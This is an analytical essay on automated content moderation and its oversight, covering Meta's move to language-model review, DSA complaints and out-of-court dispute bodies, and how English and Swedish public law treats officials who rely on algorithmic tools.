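The reports that the DSA requires only partly show how platforms divide moderation between people and software. Meta's 2023 reports showed that automated tools did most of the moderation on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The DSA also requires risk assessments, and TikTok's 2026 assessment gives a figure for one task. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, roughly 70 percent of them automatically.

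Labels are a mild measure, however, and the share for removals may be quite different. Scott and Jahangir also point out that TikTok didn't make clear whether the 75.7 million represented all the synthetic videos on its platform. Any such percentage also gives every decision equal weight. If a platform automatically deletes 99 spam comments and has a person decide whether to remove a politician's speech, it can report 99 percent automation even though a person made the decision that people would argue about.

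### The case for software

The obvious argument for automating moderation is the volume of content, and a related one is speed. A scam does its damage in the first hours, but moderators working through a queue may not get to it until the next day.

Moderation also harms the people who do it. John Milton, who attacked the licensing of books in 1644, thought a censor should be learned and judicious but would find the work "tedious and unpleasing". Today's moderators watch killings and child abuse, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators over the psychological damage. Some of the reasons Crootof and colleagues give for keeping a person in a process therefore seem weaker for moderation. For example, it is hard to defend using human moderators to save jobs if those jobs make people ill.

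Software can also detect things that a moderator would miss. Meta (2026) describes a case in which someone accessed an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looks innocent by itself, but an AI system identified the combination as a takeover. In early tests, Meta's newer systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. The company says these systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was about 80 languages.

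These results are impressive, but most of Meta's examples have a factual answer, such as whether an account belongs to a celebrity. The cases that reach the Oversight Board tend to depend on what somebody meant.

### The case for people

The usual argument for human moderators is that they understand context. The same sentence can be a threat, a joke, a quotation or a news report. The Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, accept in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the newer models could protect speech and spare reviewers, but say that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Meta says its new systems can adapt to slang, code words and niche subcultures. Both claims can be true if the models have improved but still make mistakes. Meta has published no test showing how often they misjudge satire.

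Software also does worse when posts differ from those it was trained on, a change engineers call distribution shift. Wars and coups produce such posts, at a time when mistaken removals do the most harm.

Moderation in small languages can fail in more than one way. Two weeks before the October 2024 elections in Iraqi Kurdistan, someone posted a manipulated audio clip that got more than 200,000 views. Some viewers reported it, but Meta relied on a classifier's score and decided not to label it, according to The National (2025). A better classifier alone would not have informed readers, because, as the Board pointed out, Meta had not yet made its label for manipulated media available in Sorani Kurdish.

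Human moderators can also misunderstand posts. Two of them misjudged the Taliban report, and one of two misjudged the speech in Pakistan. The people who judged the speech correctly were specialists with time to consider it. The need to understand context is therefore a better reason to have a few well-informed reviewers than many hurried ones, but it does not determine how posts should reach those reviewers. The cross-check programme sent the speech to specialists because of who had posted it, so the same video might have been removed if a private citizen had shared it.

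Lai and colleagues (2022) proposed settling this division of labour in advance, through what they called conditional delegation. People examine a model before deployment and identify the kinds of post on which they can trust it, for instance those containing a particular word. The model then acts alone only on those posts, and everything else goes to a person or a different model. Unlike an ordinary threshold, this relies on people's judgement of where the model is reliable rather than on the model's own confidence. It should catch some mistakes the model makes with high confidence, provided the people choosing the kinds of post have anticipated them.

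### Reddit's volunteers and the spring of 2020

Volunteers run Reddit's communities, and many use Automoderator, a program that applies rules the volunteers write themselves, such as removing any comment that contains a certain insult. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues studied it in 2019, partly by interviewing 16 moderators. They found that Automoderator made moderation more efficient but also created new work, because moderators had to undo its mistakes and answer the users who complained about them. For example, a rule against an insult also removes a comment that quotes the insult to condemn it. Volunteers who had joined because they cared about a community's subject now also needed the technical skill to write rules that worked.

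Reddit's moderators could read and change their rules, but a Facebook moderator has no comparable control over a classifier. The finding about added work may also apply to larger platforms, but their moderators may not have the same remedy.

The pandemic was a rough test of moderation with far fewer people. In March 2020 the large platforms sent moderators home and relied more on software. Many moderators couldn't do the work at home for privacy and security reasons. YouTube announced that it would accept more wrongful removals to avoid leaving harmful videos up. It removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, nearly twice as many as in the previous three months, and about half of the appeals succeeded, up from a quarter. The European Commission later cited that year's rise in mistaken removals and appeals to explain why the DSA should involve people.

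Facebook had partly the opposite problem. With fewer reviewers, it acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-harm, because it depended on people to find and label them. Losing moderators therefore led to too many removals where software was allowed to act alone, and too few where it wasn't. Moderation software was much weaker in 2020 than it is today, and the change was sudden, so the episode is weak evidence of how a planned transition would go now.

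The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued in April 2020 that platforms' new automated processes should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. Its staff no longer expect them to be temporary. York and McSherry (2026) look back on the group's position in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

Meta has changed direction twice since then. In January 2025 it cut back automated scanning but kept scanning for the gravest violations. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as saying the scanning had led to "too many mistakes". Meta also used large language models to take posts out of the review queue when it was sure they were harmless. In the first quarter of 2025 it acted on fewer posts, received fewer appeals and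 restored fewer posts, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

In March 2026 Meta announced that language models would take over much of the enforcement. The change was to take "the next few years" and would go ahead in each area only after the models had consistently done better than existing methods. Meta said it would rely less on outside vendors, which include companies like Accenture, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still write the rules, train and test the models, and make the most complex decisions. They also have the final say when users appeal against having their accounts disabled, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

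The transition was quick, and Meta told Axios that AI was doing 50 percent of its content review by late June, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, adds that language models had taken over about half of the requests for human review and that Meta planned to go above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. That half covers only reviews that people used to do. Older software already made most of Meta's moderation decisions without anyone's help, so the share that no person takes part in must be well over 50 percent.

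The Financial Times reported that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and cited quality.

### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

As evidence of quality, Meta told the Guardian in November 2026 that in its latest tests the new systems on average made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and found 10 percent more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reproduces the statement. Meta had given the same two figures in June.

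The models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Moving a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, so a system that improves on both is better, at least on the posts in the test.

The average could hide a good deal. Imagine a test with 900 posts in English and 100 in Sorani Kurdish:

| | Mistakes by humans | Mistakes by the model |
|---|---|---|
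| 900 posts in English | 90 | 72 |
| 100 posts in Sorani Kurdish | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 87 |

A model could make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall but 50 percent more in Kurdish. This example is hypothetical, and Meta's real results may be even across languages. But the company hasn't published a breakdown by language, the sample size or the error rate it started from, or said which humans the 13 percent refers to. Before deployment, Meta compares models with its most experienced reviewers, and outperforming them would mean more than outperforming a tired contractor.

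The test result also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. If Meta's experts set the correct answers, the test measures agreement with those experts. The models learned from past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder. Such a model can outperform the average reviewer because one person's error has little effect among millions of labels. A misunderstanding that most reviewers share is much harder to detect, since it may appear in both the training data and the answers used to test the model.

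Several employees, however, told the Guardian that the systems often misunderstand nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. According to Harrison Dupré's account of the interviews, some teams have shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and one employee who tried to raise a problem found that the teams responsible no longer existed. Users with unusual cases have more trouble reaching anyone who can help. In June, an insider had complained to the Financial Times that the models removed harmless posts or quietly limited their visibility, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast change.

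These people know the system from inside, and a test of accuracy would never detect the loss of teams they complain about. They are less able to judge whether mistakes have become more common, because staff who handle problems see the failures and not the millions of correct decisions. Some of them have also watched colleagues lose their jobs to the software. Meta has an equally clear interest in the opposite conclusion. Both accounts could be accurate, because a model can make fewer mistakes than people did while a company with fewer people gets worse at correcting them.

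Meta publishes two measures of moderation mistakes, but neither separates the models' decisions from people's. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Precision normally means the share of enforcement actions that were correct, so about one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content. This figure is much lower because it counts mistakes as a share of everything people post, and Meta removes very little of that. With 200 billion posts in a quarter, 0.1 percent would be 200 million.

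According to the same integrity reports, a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025. Human moderators also make many mistakes, but thousands of them don't start making the same one on the same day.

Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret because measurement methods change. Meta estimates how much harmful content people see by having reviewers label samples of posts. In late 2025 its estimate for nudity on Instagram rose, and the company attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta then announced that it would start using AI for these measurements too. Its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. That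 may well be right, but if similar models remove the nudity and label the samples, any type of image they fail to recognise will be missing from both the removals and the estimate.

In March, the Oversight Board's co-chairs urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. The Board has since had early, confidential access to the new system. In October it began research on language models in moderation, and in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) it asks the public, among other things, how platforms should choose which posts go to a person and how to audit the rest.

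## Do complaints and outside appeals correct moderation errors?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) brings in a person mainly when someone complains, so its protection against the software's mistakes depends on how well the complaint process works.

A user whose post has been removed can complain through the platform's own system, where Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. Under Article 21, the user can also go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, with or without complaining to the platform first. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent and expert and may not tie their reviewers' pay to the outcome. The user can sue at any stage, but few people would do so over a deleted post.

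| Route | Who decides | Who pays | Does the result bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | The platform | The platform | It is the platform's own decision |
| Dispute body | Independent reviewers | The platform; the user pays nothing or a nominal fee | No, but the platform must engage in good faith |
| Court | A judge | The parties, under national rules on costs | Yes |

*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counted eleven certified bodies in September 2026. All were free for users at the time, and the platform paid even if it won.

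Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an outside appeal by a photographer in Czechia in December 2025, after Facebook removed an artistic nude with blurred nipples. The Appeals Centre, a dispute body in Dublin, found that the photo complied with Meta's rules and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta put it back in March 2026.

### Fifty million reversals

Most corrections happen inside the platforms. Users contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years and won 30 percent of those challenges, according to European Commission figures in Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. Platforms therefore reversed about 50 million decisions, far more than any court system could have handled.

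Outside bodies handle far fewer disputes than the platforms themselves. The Appeals Centre received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. If people contest about 80 million decisions a year, as the Commission's figures imply, the Centre gets roughly one dispute for every 1,900 complaints to platforms. Other bodies also take cases, but too few to change this comparison much.

The 50 million reversals are the best evidence that complaints give people real redress. They don't show how much of the work human reviewers did, and Meta now uses language models for much of its review. They also don't show how many mistakes the platforms made.

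### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

An overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. Reviewers see only contested decisions, and people are more likely to contest a decision that is wrong, so the 30 percent overturn rate in the Commission's figures does not mean that platforms get 30 percent of all their decisions wrong.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, 2 percent of them by mistake. Of the people whose posts it wrongly removed, 10 percent appeal, as do 0.5 percent of those whose posts broke the rules.

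| | Removals | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Right | 980,000 | 4,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 6,900 |

A perfect reviewer would overturn 2,000 of the 6,900 appeals, or about 29 percent, although only 2 percent of the removals were wrong. The other 18,000 wrongly removed posts would stay down because nobody appealed them.

A platform that made five times as many mistakes could have nearly the same overturn rate. If 10 percent of its removals were wrong, and users appealed 10 percent of the wrong removals and 2.6 percent of the correct ones, a perfect reviewer would overturn about 30 percent of the appealed removals.

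The overturn rate can also fall when the process improves. Suppose the first platform makes appealing easier, so that users now appeal 20 percent of wrongful removals and 2 percent of correct ones. The reviewer corrects 4,000 mistakes instead of 2,000, but the overturn rate drops from 29 to 17 percent because appeals against correct removals rise even more.

Reviewers also make mistakes, so a low overturn rate doesn't show that a platform's original removals were correct. The rate would be zero if careful reviewers found no mistakes because the platform had made none, but it would also be zero if reviewers confirmed every removal without looking.

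### Scams that stayed online

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) says that the Centre overturned 74 percent of platforms' decisions between October 2025 and September 2026 in cases where it could review the content. The figure in its previous report, covering April 2025 to March 2026, was 59 percent. In both periods, its reviewers judged whether a platform had followed its own rules, not whether the post was legal. The Commission found that platforms made 99 percent of their decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, so this kind of review applies to most moderation.

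The mix of cases changed, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that platforms got worse. By March 2026 the Centre had decided only 45 disputes about suspected scams that platforms had left up. By September it had decided more than 1,000, and it found that the content broke the platform's rules in 86 percent of them, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* (2026). One was a deepfake video on Facebook in which a Moldovan economist appeared to promise a 2,000 percent return. Adding many cases with a high overturn rate raises the average even if platforms treat every kind of post as before.

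Who brings the disputes also affects how often the Centre disagrees with a platform. In March 2026 Vigilia Tech, a non-profit, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram around a Champions League football match. The Centre had reviewed 20 of them when it published its report, and it disagreed with Meta in all 20. An organisation that collects racist abuse has little reason to submit comments that comply with the rules.

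The 86 percent means that in at least 860 cases someone had reported a post, the platform had left it up, and independent reviewers then found that it broke the platform's own rules. That many failures are worth knowing about, however many scams the platforms caught, but the figure doesn't mean that platforms mishandle 86 percent of the scams people report.

### Winning without a review

Most people who win at the Appeals Centre win without anyone having looked at the disputed content. The Centre asks the platform for the content and, if it doesn't arrive within 30 days, may make a default decision in the user's favour. Almost three-quarters of the Centre's decisions in the year to March 2026 were default decisions.

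| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |
| Reviewed and overturned | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed and upheld | 1,193 | 12% |

Counting the defaults as overturned decisions would raise the rate from 59 to 88 percent. The same problem affects the figures of User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026) report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings. But in disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, User Rights decided 66 percent on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user. In cases with a substantive legal review, it found the platform's decision unjustified 72.1 percent of the time.

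Posts that are still online are easier to review because the reviewer can follow the link. Only the platform can see a removed post or suspended account. The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of them. Google, which owns YouTube, supplied two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested in the year to September 2026.

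The platforms have given various reasons for not sending the Centre the disputed content. Some said they couldn't locate the post that led to a suspension, and some sent only the text of the user's profile. Others argued that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21, which the Centre disputes. In 2025 a YouTube spokesperson said that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, so privacy is a less convincing explanation for why YouTube sent two items out of 850.

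Default decisions have become more common. RTÉ reported that they made up about two-thirds of the decisions against platforms in the Centre's first report, which covered November 2024 to August 2025. That was about half of all decisions. In June 2025 the Centre began to accept disputes about suspended accounts, in which a mistake can cost someone an income, and these soon became its largest category.

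A default decision doesn't show that the user was right. In the fewer than 150 account disputes where the Centre saw the content, it sided with the user only 35 percent of the time. Many of the users who won by default might have lost if the Centre had seen the content. Those with a good case gained little, since the platform doesn't have to restore the account. The Centre says frustrated users write to it every week.

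### Decisions that platforms may ignore

A decision in a user's favour helps only if the platform carries it out, and platforms differ widely in how often they do. User Rights found that platforms ended up handling content as it had recommended in 64.9 percent of cases, including those where it agreed with the platform. The rate was close to 90 percent for TikTok and about 13 percent for Meta's platforms.

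Complainants got what they asked for in 69 percent of cases at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and less than 7 percent at Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo, who report these figures, work for User Rights, a dispute body with an interest in showing that such bodies are useful and that platforms should cooperate. The gap between TikTok and Meta is harder to attribute to that interest, because User Rights measured both.

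The Appeals Centre often doesn't know whether platforms implemented its decisions. It made more than 1,000 decisions on content that three organisations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, had reported as hate speech, and sided with them in 68 percent of the disputes it reviewed. It knows of only a handful that platforms implemented. Even TikTok has a mixed record of implementing decisions. In March 2026 the non-profit International Media Support submitted a dispute about a TikTok video with a faked newsreader's voice. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April.

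An outside body can help people simply by getting the platform to reconsider, before the body issues a decision of its own. User Rights first sends the complainant's explanation to the platform, which may then reverse its decision. Such reversals settled 35.8 percent of User Rights' completed cases, though the rate was over half at one platform and around 2 percent at another.

Outside appeals are also limited by their speed. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026 and has since cut that by about two weeks. Seven weeks may be tolerable for the photographer in Czechia, but it is too long for a scam video or a post about an election the following Sunday.

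Sullivan and colleagues argue that the bodies' fee structure, which was meant to improve quality, now rewards quantity. A body paid per case earns more by taking more cases, whether or not it decides them well. A platform that pays even when it wins also saves no money on a given dispute by having decided correctly. Eder and colleagues think platforms still have an incentive to improve, since making fewer mistakes should lead to fewer disputes. Neither side has good evidence yet, and Sullivan and colleagues call for empirical research.

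On 13 November 2026, the European Commission published an outside study it had paid for, the *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*. The researchers concluded that the system works and is developing, but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures, better technical connections and good-faith cooperation. They examined five problem areas: which decisions users can challenge, how platforms share case information, how platforms tell users about the dispute bodies, what those bodies charge, and whether platforms implement the results. The study didn't assess whether any large platform had broken the law, so it puts little direct pressure on those that send no content. Platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are still negotiating recommendations on best practice.

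### From twenty clicks to two

People also have to get through the platform's own forms. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple ways to report illegal content and effective ways to challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta denied breaking the law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

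Meta's users needed between 11 and 20 clicks to report illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). They also had to give a legal explanation, and Meta urged them on the form to consult a lawyer first. Users who appealed against a moderation decision couldn't explain why they disagreed or attach evidence.

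The lack of an explanation matters most in cases where people are supposed to judge better than software. Suppose a news outlet quotes a threat to report it, and a classifier removes the post. If the outlet can't explain why it quoted the threat, the reviewer has to judge the same words with no more information than the classifier had. A reviewer who knows the subject may recognize the post as reporting, but one with a long queue may not.

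On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, as the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* confirms. Meta must do the following:

- put the form for reporting illegal content within two clicks and fill in details it already has, such as the post's address
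- let users pick a common category, such as fraud, in place of a legal explanation
- separate reports of illegal content from reports about its own rules
- remove emotionally manipulative wording, including the advice to see a lawyer
- give people who appeal a text box and let them attach up to three files

These changes should bring in more complaints and give reviewers better information. They may also lower Meta's overturn rate, as in the example above, but a lower rate wouldn't prove that the software had improved. The commitments cover reporting and internal complaints, so they don't oblige Meta to send content to dispute bodies or follow their decisions.

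Many users don't know that outside dispute bodies exist. When platforms restrict a post, they must tell users about these bodies, but the Appeals Centre says platforms have made no progress on doing so clearly. TikTok told a network of dispute bodies in August 2025 that it expected to improve its notices by the end of the year. The network asked again in December and got no reply.

### Can platforms learn from appeals?

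A successful appeal restores one post, but the software that removed it may make the same mistake again. Eder and colleagues argue that platforms could learn from the decisions against them and adjust their software's thresholds, clarify rules that moderators apply inconsistently, or improve moderators' training.

The Slovak association digiQ submitted disputes to the Appeals Centre about hate speech, most of it in Slovak, that automated filters had missed or platforms had never assessed. The Centre found violations in 84 percent of those it reviewed. This could give a platform reason to test its classifier in Slovak. The Centre has passed such cases on to the Commission, which is responsible for checking whether the largest platforms reduce the risks they create. The DSA lists implementing dispute bodies' decisions as one way to reduce those risks.

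However, platforms learn nothing from many of the dispute bodies' decisions. A default decision contains no judgment about the post. Even after a full review, the Centre decides only the individual dispute and makes no general observations about the platform's policies, though it plans to explain its decisions in more detail. A platform that ignores a decision is also unlikely to retrain its software because of it.

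On 3 December 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta's first four annual risk assessments had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged. Users who spotted such advertisements lacked adequate tools to report them. Among other remedies, the Commission suggested better training and resources for human reviewers. Meta can still reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

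Even platforms that want to learn from appeals get an unrepresentative sample of their mistakes. Users with time, confidence and a good command of the language are more likely to complain, and organisations submit posts on the subjects they campaign about. A platform that adjusted its software to satisfy these groups could neglect mistakes that affect everyone else. Appeals can reveal a type of mistake the company hadn't noticed, but finding out how common it is requires checking a random sample of decisions, including uncontested ones.

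According to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026), the Commission asked for public evidence on how the DSA is working, including its complaint systems and dispute bodies, the day after its finding on scam advertisements. The system already works for users whose complaints succeed. On the evidence so far, an outside appeal is worth making against TikTok but mostly has little effect against Meta, unless Meta starts to send the disputed content to the dispute bodies and act on their decisions.

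## What does public law ask when officials, police and judges use algorithmic advice?

Public law governs how authorities use their powers, and judges developed much of it long before officials had software. A government department must obey a court order, unlike a social network, which can ignore an outside dispute body's recommendation. Public law matters particularly for hybrid decisions because a British authority that gives an official a meaningful part in a decision avoids the safeguards of Article 22C, but the official must still decide lawfully.

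In England, people usually enforce these duties through judicial review. The judge normally asks only whether the authority had the power to make the decision, followed a fair procedure and reached a result that a reasonable authority could reach, not whether the decision was correct. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to government lawyers, considers how these tests apply to automated decisions. Lord Sales is a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, so the lecture suggests how senior judges may think, although it isn't legally binding.

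### Whose decision is it?

Sales says that before an authority adopts any software, it should ask whether it has the legal power to make decisions that way. Parliament usually gives a power to a particular minister or body. English courts accept that civil servants may act in a minister's name, because no minister could handle every case, but Sales warns against assuming that the same applies to a computer. Software that assists an active human decision-maker raises less difficulty.

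The same difficulty arises if the human lets the software decide. In 1970 an English court cancelled a housing minister's refusal to let a company, Lavender, dig gravel on good farmland. The minister's policy was to refuse such requests whenever the agriculture minister objected, so the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that Parliament had given to the housing minister. An official who refuses every applicant with a high risk score is open to the same criticism. Sales suggests that relying on software could be lawful if the official meets conditions much like those in the ICO's guidance on meaningful involvement.

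Officials also must not "fetter" their discretion, which means following a rule so rigidly that they refuse to consider exceptions. A council may treat £900 a month as its normal limit for reasonable rent, but it has to listen to a wheelchair user who cannot find a suitable flat for less than £950. Sales quotes an older judgment that an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". Sales also acknowledges that courts increasingly value consistent policies, provided the policies leave room for unusual cases, and that software can help to apply them.

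An official must consider everything relevant to a decision and nothing irrelevant. An official who looks only at an algorithm's score may overlook a relevant fact in the file. Officials may also rely on something irrelevant if they use a score for a purpose its designers never intended, such as treating a prediction of missed appointments as a sign of dishonesty.

English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes often impose one, and fairness sometimes requires it. Courts distrust reasons that an authority composes after someone challenges the decision. Sales expects courts to be somewhat more receptive to later explanations of automated decisions, since the software often can't produce reasons at once. He also expects them to look closely at a decision if the responsible official can't explain it either.

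Fairness can also entitle people to put their case, sometimes in person. A hearing may bring out a fact that no form covered. Sales also values hearings because they give people the experience of being listened to by another human being, which software can't provide however accurate it is.

### What did the official know about the software?

An official who reads the whole file can still act unlawfully by failing to find out enough. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1976). Tameside, a borough near Manchester, had planned to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, which take children of all abilities. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, although it had little time to select their pupils and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education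 secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the minister. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) sets out the two questions that one of the judges, Lord Diplock, asked. The first was whether the minister had asked the right question, which was whether the council was behaving unreasonably rather than whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The second was whether the minister had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

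Huq argues that this duty to inquire extends to software. Once a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case. Suppose a council refuses someone a tenancy because a tool predicts rent arrears. The council would need to know that the applicant's income figure is correct and whether anyone has tested the tool on similar applicants. How much it must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the prediction.

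The duty has limits. In 2014 a group claiming descent from relatives of Richard III argued that the government should have consulted more widely before the king's remains were reburied in Leicester. The High Court disagreed. It held that authorities mainly decide for themselves what to investigate and that, even when further inquiries would have been sensible, a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had.

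The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq cites, doubts that this test is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is enough, because information about a tool's reliability becomes central to a rational decision once an authority relies substantially on the tool. This approach needs no new law, but the claimant still has to show that the missing information was central, and usually doesn't know what the official knew.

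Court procedure adds to the claimant's problem. Judicial review normally involves no witnesses, few experts and little disclosure of documents, because judges rely on the authority to explain itself candidly. Sales expects challenges to software to need more of all three, which would make them slower and more expensive.

Placing the duty on the authority as a whole also makes sense, because some faults, like the uneven referrals by DWP's fraud model, show up only in statistics. The article *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines Tameside as one possible way to challenge authorities that fail to collect such information about their systems.

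Parliament, rather than the courts, may answer some of these questions. In September 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, announced a project on automated decisions in the public sector. According to Mondaq's *AI and public law where are we now*, the Commission accepts that the law is unsettled on whether an authority may use automation to carry out a particular statutory function.

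### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has given its officials two generative AI tools. One summarises the claimant's interview, and the other searches information about the country the claimant fled and writes up what it finds. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the campaign group commissioned, applies the Tameside duty to both.

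In the Home Office's pilot, 9 percent of the interview summaries were inaccurate. The opinion found no explanation of how the department measured this, so the errors might be wrong dates or missing accounts of torture. For the search tool, the opinion found only that 5 percent of users were not confident in its accuracy. That figure describes users' impressions and could be far from the real error rate.

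The opinion argues that the Home Office has a heightened duty to inquire, because a mistake could send someone back to persecution. Before adopting the tools, the department should have measured their errors, tested them for bias, checked their effect on the quality of decisions and considered alternatives. It should then keep monitoring them.

On this view, an official who uses a summary but also reads all the original material would be acting lawfully. But if the official reads the summary instead of the transcript, and it leaves out a threat against the claimant's brother, the official has failed to consider relevant evidence, even though the software processed it. The summaries do not refer back to the transcript, which makes such omissions harder to spot.

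The opinion also argues that fairness entitles claimants to know about the tool and to see their own summary. This seems its most practical proposal, since the claimant is the person most likely to notice that the brother is missing from it. However, the opinion argues only one side and relies on published information, so the Home Office may have done more testing than it has made public.

### Police facial recognition

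Courts have considered whether a human check excuses an authority from examining its software. South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers looked at each match before acting on it. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, won a challenge to the practice in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The court found that the rules left individual officers too much choice about whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras.

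The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as British equality law required. The force pointed out that an officer always checked the match. The court held that this check did not replace investigating the software itself, partly because people also make mistakes, especially when identifying faces.

New Law Journal's *Courts tighten scrutiny of AI and public power* (2026) reports that a later challenge to police use of live facial recognition failed because clear safeguards and proportionality requirements governed that use. The Divisional Court stressed that broad discretion is not automatically unlawful. Officers had also checked the matches in the earlier South Wales case, so the comparison suggests that the rules around a system can matter more to its legality than whether a human is involved.

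### Trelleborg's automated social assistance

The question of legal power arose in Trelleborg, a municipality of about 46,000 people in southern Sweden. In 2017 it began to automate decisions on social assistance, the benefit of last resort. A caseworker handles a person's first application, and software handles the monthly renewals that claimants must submit. The software follows a fairly simple decision tree and checks the claimant's income against records held by other authorities. The number of caseworkers processing applications fell from eleven to three.

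The municipality of Trelleborg denied that these decisions were fully automated. It argued that a person still judged whether each claimant was available for work, and that an official was formally responsible for every case. The social workers' union thought that Trelleborg had unlawfully handed its power to a robot. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare* explains that Swedish law gave such decisions to municipal committees, which could delegate them to an employee. Software is not an employee, and an official who never looks at a renewal has not decided it in any ordinary sense.

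Swedish legislators later settled the point about power by amending the Local Government Act, which has allowed municipalities to automate decisions since July 2022. The amendment leaves open whether a particular decision tree applies the benefit rules correctly, and outsiders can only judge that if they can find out how the software works.

Two people tried to do so. Fredrik Ramel, a radio journalist, asked for the source code under Sweden's principle of public access to official documents, which dates from 1766. In February 2020 an administrative court of appeal ruled in Ramel's favour. The municipality owned the software, which a company had written for it, so no supplier had a commercial interest to protect. The court thought that disclosure would not harm any individual.

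That last assumption proved wrong. Journalists at another outlet, *Dagens Samhälle*, then obtained the code and found that it contained names, personal identity numbers and details of elderly people's home care. AlgorithmWatch reports that analysing the code produced little transparency but exposed the personal data of hundreds of people.

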